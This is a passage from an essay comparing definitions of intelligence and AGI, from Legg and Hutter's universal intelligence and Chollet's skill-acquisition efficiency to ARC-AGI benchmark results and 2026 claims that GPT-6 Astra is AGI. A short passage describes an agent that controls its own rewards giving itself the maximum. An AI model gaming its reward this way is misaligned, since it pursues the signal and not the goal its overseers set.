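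Legg and Veness tried the test on six agents. One acted at random, one kept track of the average reward for each action, three used versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and one, MC-AIXI, was a practical approximation of AIXI. When the agents had 100,000 rounds to learn in each environment, their scores fell in the order Legg and Veness expected, with MC-AIXI highest and the random agent at zero. In shorter trials MC-AIXI did less well relative to the others, apparently because it builds a more complex model of its environment and takes longer to learn it.

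This shows that the approximation is workable and doesn't produce absurd rankings, at least for agents researchers could already rank. It is little evidence of how people would score. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that they didn't know how well a human would do, and suspected that some learning programs might not be far behind. Legg and Veness mention a simpler test, by another group, in which people did no better than basic Q-learning. They suspect that the test's random patterns suited algorithms better than humans. If people also did no better than basic Q-learning on a good approximation of universal intelligence, the definition would have trouble meeting Carnap's criterion of similarity to ordinary use.

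In Legg and Veness's version of the test, rewards can be negative, and each environment has a second version with all the rewards reversed. The first bit of each program determines which version the agent faces. They did this so that random behaviour would score zero. But an agent that ignored its rewards and pursued its own aim, whether curing diseases or spreading them, would also average zero, because it would lose in one version of an environment whatever it gained in the other.

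### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Universal intelligence therefore depends on a "reference machine", the idealised computer on which the programs run. Legg and Veness give the example of a machine resembling the programming language Lisp, which is good at handling lists. Environments built around lists would have short programs and count for more, so an agent good with lists would look more intelligent.

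In theory, the choice of machine matters little for complexity itself. Any such machine can imitate any other by running a translation program first, so changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But even a small change in K can change which agent ranks higher. In the worked example, suppose another machine makes A's program one bit shorter and B's and C's one bit longer. The weights become 1/2, 1/16 and 1/16, and the specialist now beats the generalist by 0.5125 to 0.4625.

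Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how heavily an agent's score can depend on the choice of weights. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to maximum reward forever ("heaven") or to no reward forever ("hell"). They then choose the weights so that this environment counts for 99.9 percent of the total. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action, which it can get right only by luck.

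Leike and Hutter also prove that some choice of machine brings the score of AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, as close to zero as we like. And for any agent that a computer could run, some machine puts its score very close to the maximum. This includes an agent that does nothing at all, which scores well if the machine gives a very large weight to an environment where doing anything ends all future reward. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter is one of the measure's two inventors.

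Defenders can reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter expected simple, natural machines to give similar rankings, particularly for very capable agents. Legg and Veness used the first machine they tried, a programming language with eight symbols, and their results stayed much the same when they made minor changes to it. They acknowledge that this is a single data point.

Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. We could define it as one that is easy to translate to and from some standard machine, but we would still have to choose the standard.

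Universal intelligence is therefore a family of measures, one for each machine, and whoever uses it has to defend a choice.

The choice of machine can reintroduce values. Someone could pick a machine on which environments that reward cruelty have very long programs, and kind agents would then outrank cruel ones. The formula also permits a choice that would rank cruel agents above kind ones.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), a paper on comparing agents of this kind, raises a related problem. Environments of complexity 100 or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text. On a simple machine, an environment with a recognisable bystander in it would need a far longer program, so the refusal to hurt him would hardly affect the real score. Any fixed preference that matters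 in very simple environments, such as always choosing "left", would affect it.

Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex machine could imitate the real world, so that each challenge would be about as likely in the test as it is in life. This would make the score more relevant to people, but the machine would be much harder to build. Its designers would also have to decide how often the test rewards helping people.

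### Reducing every goal to one number

The formula assumes that a single stream of numbers can represent any goal. Legg and Veness think it can represent practically any problem, from playing chess to writing an award-winning novel. An award is easy to turn into a number, but some goals are harder. A doctor may want both to comfort her patients and to be honest with them. A single reward has to fix how much honesty a given amount of comfort is worth, and she may not think there is any such amount.

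One reply is that she has to choose anyway, and if her choices are consistent enough, an observer could assign numbers that fit them. This works as an account of her behaviour, but it doesn't show that she cares about the numbers. A mother who wants her son to be safe would not be satisfied by a false message that he is, whereas an agent that seeks only reward has no reason to care where the reward comes from.

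Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the universe doesn't assign rewards to particular agents, and that in humans the reward is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. But an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets what happens and gives out the rewards. To keep their model simple, they treat the goal system as part of the environment.

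Whichever model we use, the agent doesn't choose its final goal. It can still show good judgement about intermediate goals, such as whether to climb the slide, and in a complicated environment that may be most of what we mean by choosing goals well. But it can't conclude that the reward isn't worth having. One definition in Legg and Hutter's collection, by the AI researcher H. Nakashima, is more open on this point. It describes intelligence as processing information properly in a complex environment, where the system acquires its criteria for what is proper as it goes.

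### Being able and being willing

Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having an objective or wanting to act on one. They set such cases aside because the intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. Goertzel made much the same point in *Structure of Intelligence* (1993), writing that intelligence "which is not used at all cannot be measured".

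This may be right about intelligence that an agent never uses for anything, but most unwillingness is limited to particular situations. A chess master who refuses to play for money may play brilliantly for fun, and anyone who has watched those games knows how good she is. Yet in an environment where the reward is for winning games played for money, she scores zero under the formula, as would someone who didn't know the rules.

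Leike and Hutter give the clearest example, an agent they call AIXI's twin sister, which tries to get as little reward as it can and has the lowest possible score. It has to understand its environments as well as AIXI does, because minimising reward takes as much skill as maximising it. If we reversed all the rewards, it would become a reward maximiser. It is hard to think of this agent as stupid, let alone as the least intelligent agent possible. The formula therefore measures ability combined with the willingness to use it for reward.

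We could fix this by asking how well an agent would do if it tried. We can usually find this out for people by asking them to try or offering them money, but the answer is much less clear for an arbitrary machine. Suppose a weather program contains a complete chess program that it never runs. Whether it "could" play chess depends on how much rewiring we allow, and with enough rewiring, even a machine with no chess program could. Legg and Hutter avoid this difficulty by measuring only what the agent does, which loses little for an engineer who also chooses the machine's goals.

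### Optimisation power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in 2008 that starts from the agent's own preferences instead of a reward. We list the outcomes that could have happened, rank them by how much the agent wants them, and find what fraction are at least as good as the one it got. The smaller the fraction, the greater the agent's "optimisation power", which Yudkowsky counts in bits:

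optimisation power = −log₂(fraction of outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

Suppose a gardener could plant a flower bed in 1,024 ways. If she prefers the one she chose to all the others, the fraction of ways at least as good as hers is 1/1,024, and her optimisation power is 10 bits. If 256 of the ways, including hers, are at least as good, the fraction is 1/4 and her optimisation power is 2 bits.

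This measure is also neutral about aims, so a devoted nurse and a devoted poisoner could both score 10 bits. But it doesn't penalise an agent for having its own aims. The generalist that refused to hurt the bystander wanted him to stay unhurt, so its refusal counts as a success.

One difficulty is that we need to know what the agent wants. If we infer this only from what happens, every outcome can look like a success. A rock that rolls to the bottom of a hill would seem very good at reaching the bottom of hills. The result also depends on how we count the possible outcomes, much as universal intelligence depends on the reference machine. And a single outcome may be due to luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of a million to one scores about 20 bits, though all they did was buy a ticket. To tell skill from luck, we would have to look at many occasions and decide how much each should count.

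## Should learning, prediction or thrift count instead of success?

On Legg and Hutter's measure, an enormous table of prepared answers could score as high as any agent that works things out for itself. Most people would hesitate to call the table intelligent, though they might call whoever filled it in intelligent. Several researchers think a definition should count something other than success, such as how well a system learns, how few resources it needs or how well it predicts.

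### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* explains that "insufficient" means the system has limited computing power, new tasks can arrive at any moment, and it can't restrict what they will be about. A doctor in an emergency department works under these conditions. She can't read every relevant study before she treats a patient, and the next patient may have a condition she has never seen. A program that sorts lists has all the knowledge it needs, so it isn't intelligent by this definition, however fast it sorts.

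A system with unlimited computing power would not need intelligence in Wang's sense. His definition therefore excludes AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's ranking, which considers every computable environment before each move and so never has to decide what is worth thinking about. This exclusion seems odd, because AIXI would make better decisions than the doctor. But nobody can build AIXI, and much of what we recognise as thinking, including guessing, taking shortcuts and ignoring most of what we know, makes sense only for a mind with limited time and information.

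Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for measuring how fast a system's problem-solving score rises rather than the score itself. An ordinary program's score never changes, so its rate is zero. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off, so its rate falls to zero. Wang designed his own reasoning system, NARS, to keep adapting for as long as it runs.

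He finds support in the original IQ formula, which divides mental age by real age and so gives a rate of growth. Even without the division, a child who is ahead of others at ten has probably learned faster, because people start life with roughly similar abilities. This inference fails for computers, because a program can score highly as soon as someone installs it.

A system's rate of improvement depends heavily on the test. A beginner at chess can improve more in a month than a grandmaster can in ten years, and a system that already answers every question correctly can't improve at all. Wang accepts that no single test can determine how intelligent a system is. He suggests ranking each system by the percentage of comparable systems it beats, though its rank would change whenever someone built a new system.

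### Learning a lot from a little

The AI researcher François Chollet also values learning over performance. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience.

Chollet's reason is that developers can make a system good at almost any particular task by giving it enough data or built-in knowledge, even if it can't do anything else. We can reasonably infer that a strong human chess player is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a chess program, and Chollet attributes the intelligence involved to the researchers who wrote it.

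His formula is long, but each task contributes roughly this much to the total:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Value is how much the tester cares about the task. Skill is the average score in new situations. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Both are measured as a share of the information in the shortest good solution. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of that solution that would still be missing given the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that handles the practice material perfectly. The system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks, with a penalty for tasks it learns only some of the time.

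Suppose that two programs learn a puzzle game, one from ten practice levels and the other from a million, and that both then score 0.8 on new levels. The game has a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both programs start with priors of 0.1. Each of the ten levels gives the first program 0.03 of the solution, so its experience is 0.3. The second program learns slowly and needs many repetitions of the same lesson. The formula counts a lesson as new until the program has absorbed it, so these repetitions add to the program's experience. Suppose the total is 3,000.

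- Ten levels: 1 × 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.2
- A million levels: 1 × 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 3,000) ≈ 0.00016

The programs are equally skilled, but the first scores about 7,500 times higher. The number of levels doesn't matter in itself. If the second program had learned all it needed from its first ten levels, and the rest had repeated them, its experience would also be 0.3 and the two would tie. If instead the million levels were so varied that every new level closely resembled at least one of them, the generalisation difficulty would be close to zero, and so would the program's score.

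Chollet's treatment of generalisation also departs from Legg and Hutter's reliance on Occam's razor. In his example, a program learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and then has to label −0.1, which is also "true". The simple rule "true if greater than zero" fits both practice points but gets the new one wrong. A longer program that stores the practice points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet argues that the shortest program fitting past data discards information that might be useful later. One example can't show that storing more is usually better, and it would be easy to choose a new point that the simple rule labels correctly and the longer program doesn't.

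The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett shares Chollet's doubts about simplicity and Wang's emphasis on scarcity. In a 2025 overview of AGI research, he treats intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, so a system is more intelligent if it can adapt with less data and energy. He recommends choosing the "weakest" hypothesis that fits the examples, meaning the one that rules out least. If a child has seen only brown dogs, "dogs are brown" is the shorter hypothesis, but "dogs are brown, black or white" is weaker and will still hold when the child sees a black dog. However, which hypothesis is weakest depends on how we describe and count the possibilities, a problem much like Legg and Hutter's choice of reference machine.

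The main drawback of Chollet's definition is that it counts knowledge against a system. Albus called a bee intelligent because it navigates successfully by instinct. On Chollet's definition, the bee's navigation shows almost no intelligence, because the bee was born with the skill. Similarly, if two medical students end up equally good at diagnosis after the same training, his definition makes the one who started with more relevant knowledge less intelligent. This seems right as a measure of how well they learn, but it gives a patient no reason to prefer either of them. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the "one true" definition, and offers his as a useful target for research.

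No one can calculate the formula exactly either, because it uses the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's does. Comparing people with machines is even harder, because nobody knows how much relevant knowledge evolution has built into people.

The formula has no term for what the system wants. Chollet assumes that the system is trying to become skilled, and writes that he does "not attempt to model why" it should. The tester's values affect the score, because the tester decides how much each skill is worth. A system that refused to learn how to torture people would lose points only if the tester gave that skill some value.

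### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to apply his definition without calculating the formula. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule, such as filling in all the closed shapes, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles assume only knowledge that Chollet thinks people have from birth or soon after, such as a basic grasp of objects, numbers and shapes.

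People find the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles from the original version scored 97 and 98 percent. For the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it. AI systems used to do far worse, but they have caught up quickly. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25 percent and that three other teams passed 85 percent.

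Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and attributes the result to many design and training choices, none of which was decisive on its own. If intelligence lies in the process that produces a skill, some of the credit for such a system belongs to its engineers.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games with no instructions. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain that a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game. A score of 100 percent means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Scoring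 by number of actions is close to Chollet's idea, since each action gives the player some experience of the game.

The best score was 0.51 percent at launch and 7.78 percent by July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in another. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, explains the difference. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up uses an adapter that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions.

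The table combines the figures in ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to late November 2026, with the standard scores that Faisal reports.

| Model | Standard set-up | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra comes first with the adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up. So the test measures the model together with the software around it. The adapter seems the fairer comparison with people, who can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But the standard set-up treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions too.

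With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level is the median among the people who completed it, so it excludes those who gave up. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems would still need more exploration than people even after they could win the games, and calls the result a "material milestone".

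Astra's score doesn't show that it is more intelligent than people by Chollet's formula. The score counts only what a player does during the game, while the formula also counts the relevant knowledge a player starts with. A language model starts with whatever it learned from a vast amount of text and other training. Leaving that knowledge out matters little if the games are unlike anything in the training, but nobody has measured how much of the training was relevant.

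Some researchers avoid this problem by starting with a blank model. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. It scored 44 percent on the first version of ARC and 7 percent on the second. The best language models score 98.5 percent on the first version. Vakde's model is less capable, but it may well be the more efficient learner. Vakde regards ARC as still unsolved for systems that learn from so little data.

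ARC Prize also said from the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same position always has the same result, so they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The next version, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas. ARC-AGI-3 is also limited as a test of choosing aims. ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, but the player only has to find out which goal the designers had in mind.

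### How much should thrift count?

Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system uses information. He notes that we could also count computing power, time, energy or the risks a system takes while learning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost and states that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

A definition of intelligence that simply divided success by cost would give strange results, even though we tend to think a student who solves a problem in three lines is cleverer than one who takes thirty pages. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program with no neural network that solves 13.33 percent of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It costs $0.000035 per puzzle, or about a fortieth of a cent for each one it gets right. Few systems solve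 puzzles that cheaply, yet it fails on most puzzles that ordinary people can solve. A program that solved one easy puzzle for almost nothing might score even better. One version of Chollet's formula deals with this by counting only learning that reaches a minimum level of skill, which the tester chooses.

Cost also depends on what we include. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses, but the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Using less reasoning doesn't always save money, either. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra cost about $50,000 to run with no extra reasoning and scored 35.2 percent, while at the highest reasoning setting it cost about $26,000 and scored 62.7 percent.

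### Predicting what will happen

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, and this teaches them many other things. A model needs some geography to continue "the capital of Kenya is" and arithmetic to continue "17 times 6 is". In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues that prediction is fundamental to intelligence, and even to life. He describes intelligence as an ability to model, predict and influence one's own future.

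Prediction is easy to measure. Researchers usually score forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit, and one who gave it 1/8 loses 3 bits. The best forecaster is the one with the smallest total loss. The comparison is fair only if everyone predicts the same things, because a man who sits in a dark, silent room can predict his next experience almost perfectly.

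Defining intelligence purely by prediction would also separate ability from aims more cleanly than Legg and Hutter's reward formula does. Their formula ranks AIXI's reward-avoiding twin last, but the twin predicts the world as well as AIXI does, so a prediction-based definition would count them as equally intelligent. An agent that refused to hurt a bystander for a reward would not be rated less intelligent for refusing, provided it could foresee what would happen if it hurt them.

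But prediction alone seems too little. A printed tide table gives excellent predictions but can't use them. Chen thinks definitions based on prediction explain a lot and are practical to test, but don't adequately explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with "gainability", the ability to benefit from those predictions. The definition covers both spontaneous predictions and those made in reaction to something, and Chen uses it to account for creativity and planning as well as learning.

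In Greek myth, Cassandra foresaw the fall of Troy, but a curse ensured that nobody believed her, so she gained nothing from her perfect foresight. A merchant who merely suspected trouble and left in time would have gained more. Whether that makes him more intelligent depends on why she failed. If the curse was to blame, it is hard to call her less intelligent, just as it would be hard to call someone stupid for having no car to escape a flood. Like McCarthy's, Chen's definition needs some way to separate what the mind contributes to a gain from what luck, money and other people's cooperation contribute.

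The word "benefit" also brings goals back into the definition. An outcome is a benefit only by some standard. If the standard is what the agent wants, Chen's definition comes close to the goal-achievement definition with prediction added. If it is the agent's survival or welfare, then a woman who foresees a fire and runs in to save a neighbour's child has not benefited from her prediction. Chen warns against defining intelligence with words that readers understand differently, and "benefit" is arguably one of them.

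### Where do the goals come from?

All these definitions assume that an agent with something to do already exists. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to this, using Legg and Hutter's definition as their main example. They argue that defining a goal means defining a problem, and that intelligence begins earlier, as the problem takes shape.

A girl inherits her grandmother's violin. At eight she wants to make a noise, at twelve she wants to play the tunes her friends like, and at twenty she wants to write music unlike anything she has heard. We could measure how well she achieves each goal. But she didn't start with the last goal, and working out what she wanted to write may have taken more intelligence than writing it.

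Weinbaum and Veitas also consider whether a definition could cover every goal at once. They think this would be absurd because whatever an agent does to achieve some goals will work against others. An agent can act intelligently only once it has a point of view from which some outcomes are better than others, and that point of view can develop gradually. They therefore describe "open-ended intelligence" as a process in which agents, their goals and the distinction between an agent and its surroundings all develop together. One of their examples is a baby learning to talk.

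Their claim that the standard definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents is weaker. They argue that nobody can determine in advance how those agents will respond. But Legg and Hutter's agent doesn't know in advance how any environment will respond, and a computable environment can contain other agents if they are computable too.

Their own account is hard to use because it offers no way to tell which of two people or programs has more open-ended intelligence, and they concede that the concept can "never be spoken of clearly". It therefore does badly on Carnap's criterion of exactness. They present it as a complement to the usual definition rather than a replacement, which makes their claim more modest and more plausible. Engineers can keep measuring how well a system reaches its goals while psychologists study how children come to have goals.

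The process they describe could produce a devoted nurse or a swindler. We can't work out which goals an intelligent person should have from how people's goals form, so even this definition, which covers goals in the most detail, doesn't require good ones.

| Intelligence as | Rewards | Ignores | Condition on aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Continuing to improve | Skill that never changes | None |
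| Adaptation with little data and energy | Economical adaptation | Success due to abundant resources | None |
| Efficient learning | Gaining skill from little information | Built-in skill | None, but the tester decides which skills matter |
| Prediction alone | Accurate forecasts | What the system does with them | None |
| Prediction and benefit | Forecasts that pay off | Insight that brings no gain | None, but it needs a standard of benefit |
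| Open-ended process | The formation of agents and goals | How well a finished agent performs | None, though it seeks to explain how aims form |

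## What do definitions of artificial general intelligence include?

Most of the definitions discussed so far treat intelligence as a matter of degree. But a company that wants to announce artificial general intelligence, or a government that wants to regulate it, needs a threshold. Nearly all the proposed thresholds compare machines with people.

The physicist Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that he meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can take over essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg independently came up with the term in 2001, and Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used it as the title of a book. Their description of AGI requires a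 reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control and the ability to learn to solve new problems, but doesn't mention people.

### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is ambiguous. "Most" could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best in each trade. The definition also doesn't exclude physical work, so a system that did office work brilliantly but couldn't plaster a wall or lift a patient might qualify, depending on how much of the economy we count as office work.

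The wording is the same in 2026, but OpenAI's leaders seem less attached to it. In *Our principles*, published in April, chief executive Sam Altman (2026) repeated that AGI should benefit all of humanity but didn't define the term. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's emphasis has shifted from AGI to who holds power over AI. The definition also used to matter contractually, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a clause that AGI would trigger. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that a fixed term has replaced that clause, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now describes AGI as more of an idea that guides the company's mission.

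### Breadth and level

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single dividing line with a scale, the Levels of AGI. They rate a system's breadth (narrow or general) separately from its performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. "Skilled" means that a system's translations, for example, are compared with those of people who can translate. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is rated Virtuoso in performance but narrow in breadth.

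The lowest general level, "Emerging AGI", includes the systems of about 2024. On this scale, AGI had been reached, at its lowest level, two years before anyone at OpenAI claimed it. Even careful readers interpret the scale differently. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes Morris and her colleagues as placing current systems in narrow AI rather than at any level of genuine AGI.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and her colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, and don't require it to have a body. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that "narrow" and "general" are too coarse, and propose five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. A system that can translate, program and draft contracts but can't make sense of a photograph is hard to place in either of the two categories.

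### Matching an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, each worth 10 percent of the total score, and a score of 100 percent counts as AGI. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday, or judging whether a shopper knows that a sealed can contains mouldy crisps.

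GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers can partly make up for the missing memory by giving the model a very long record of what has happened so far. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of workaround a "capability contortion" and think it fails on work that lasts for weeks.

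They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90 percent and still have no long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes other ways of averaging the ten marks, so that strengths can't hide severe weaknesses. An ordinary average of GPT-5's marks gives 57 percent. A geometric average, which multiplies the ten marks together and takes the tenth root, gives zero, because one of the marks is zero. Zero seems too low for a system that can do calculus, but 57 percent may overstate how close it is to general intelligence.

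Hendrycks and colleagues leave money out of their definition of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly treated AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can be worth billions without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that makes human labour obsolete.

The definition doesn't explicitly require autonomy either. Aguilera Briones points out that definitions built on human intelligence tests leave out autonomous agency, without making clear whether performing well when prompted is enough. If it is, a system that only answers questions could be AGI, though it couldn't be under OpenAI's definition.

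In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a successor to its Levels, by Burnell and colleagues. They also use ten headings, but different ones: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They want evaluators to give the same unpublished tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile shows what percentage of these adults the system beats under each heading.

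Burnell and colleagues set no single pass mark. They treat a score below the human median under any heading as a significant weakness, and would want more scrutiny even of a system that reached the 99th percentile under all ten. The comparison group has also changed since 2023. Knowing more law than the median school leaver is much easier than knowing more than the median lawyer, so a system could do well on the new profile and still fall short of "Competent" on many of the old tasks.

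### Had AGI arrived in September 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre.

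*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, a research association, notes that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The paper compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which resembles everyday office processes. Its best result on the games of ARC-AGI-3 was near-perfect.

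Within days OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger, unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the other model's work, since a claim that Astra is AGI has to rest on Astra's own abilities.

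The table applies each definition to this evidence.

| Definition | Threshold | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Beats humans at most paid work, with high autonomy | Not shown |
| Levels of AGI | "Emerging" or above | AGI at the lowest level at least; "Competent" is unsettled |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 percent across ten abilities | No published score; probably not AGI |
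| Burnell and colleagues | None; a profile against human percentiles | Nobody can draw the full profile yet |

OpenAI's own definition gives Brockman little support. The score of 41.4 percent on office processes seems low for a system that outperforms people at most office work, although the benchmark doesn't compare it with human workers, who might also find the tasks hard. The obvious test would be GDPval, which OpenAI created to compare AI systems with professionals on tasks from their own jobs, but OpenAI has published no GDPval score for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). The evidence on autonomy is also mixed. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 percent.

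The Levels are easier to meet, because a system can count as AGI before it performs well. Astra surely counts as at least "Emerging", since weaker models did. Whether it is "Competent" depends on which tasks are on the list and how many of them count as "most". The consultancy Forrester reached a similar conclusion in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

Memory may keep Astra from meeting the Hendrycks definition, which requires full marks for storing new long-term memories, where GPT-5 scored zero. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In the ARC games, Astra invented compact notations to keep track of what it had learned, but Huxiu reports that it couldn't carry them over from one task to the next. If it has no other way to store experience, it can't score above 90 percent, however well it does in mathematics.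 Burnell and colleagues' profile is also hard to apply. They found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and were still developing new tests.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, thought Astra impressive but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI. He later accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen, and said a system should complete at least eight of them. Forrester complains that Marcus was shifting the standard from a definition he had helped to write towards something more like superintelligence. The complaint is weaker because no one has shown that Astra met the earlier definition.

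Researchers who have worked on general intelligence for decades disagree just as much. Musser interviewed three of them for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article. Agüera y Arcas, the Google researcher who considers prediction fundamental to intelligence, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while early language models were general but barely articulate. Learning to predict text gives a model knowledge wide enough for people to ask it to do an open-ended range of things.

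Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, doesn't think today's systems are general, and a higher score on a benchmark of office tasks wouldn't change his mind. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a human, to have read far less, and still to learn and reason much better. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning.

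Goertzel has used Astra and says it only does things he could do himself, but faster. Most people couldn't do everything Goertzel can, so this is a demanding standard. He also complains that Astra lacks a creative spark, which is harder to test. Burnell and colleagues left creativity off their list of faculties partly because people disagree so much about which original work is good. Goertzel regards the human level as "an arbitrary point", and on that view none of the thresholds in the table is special.

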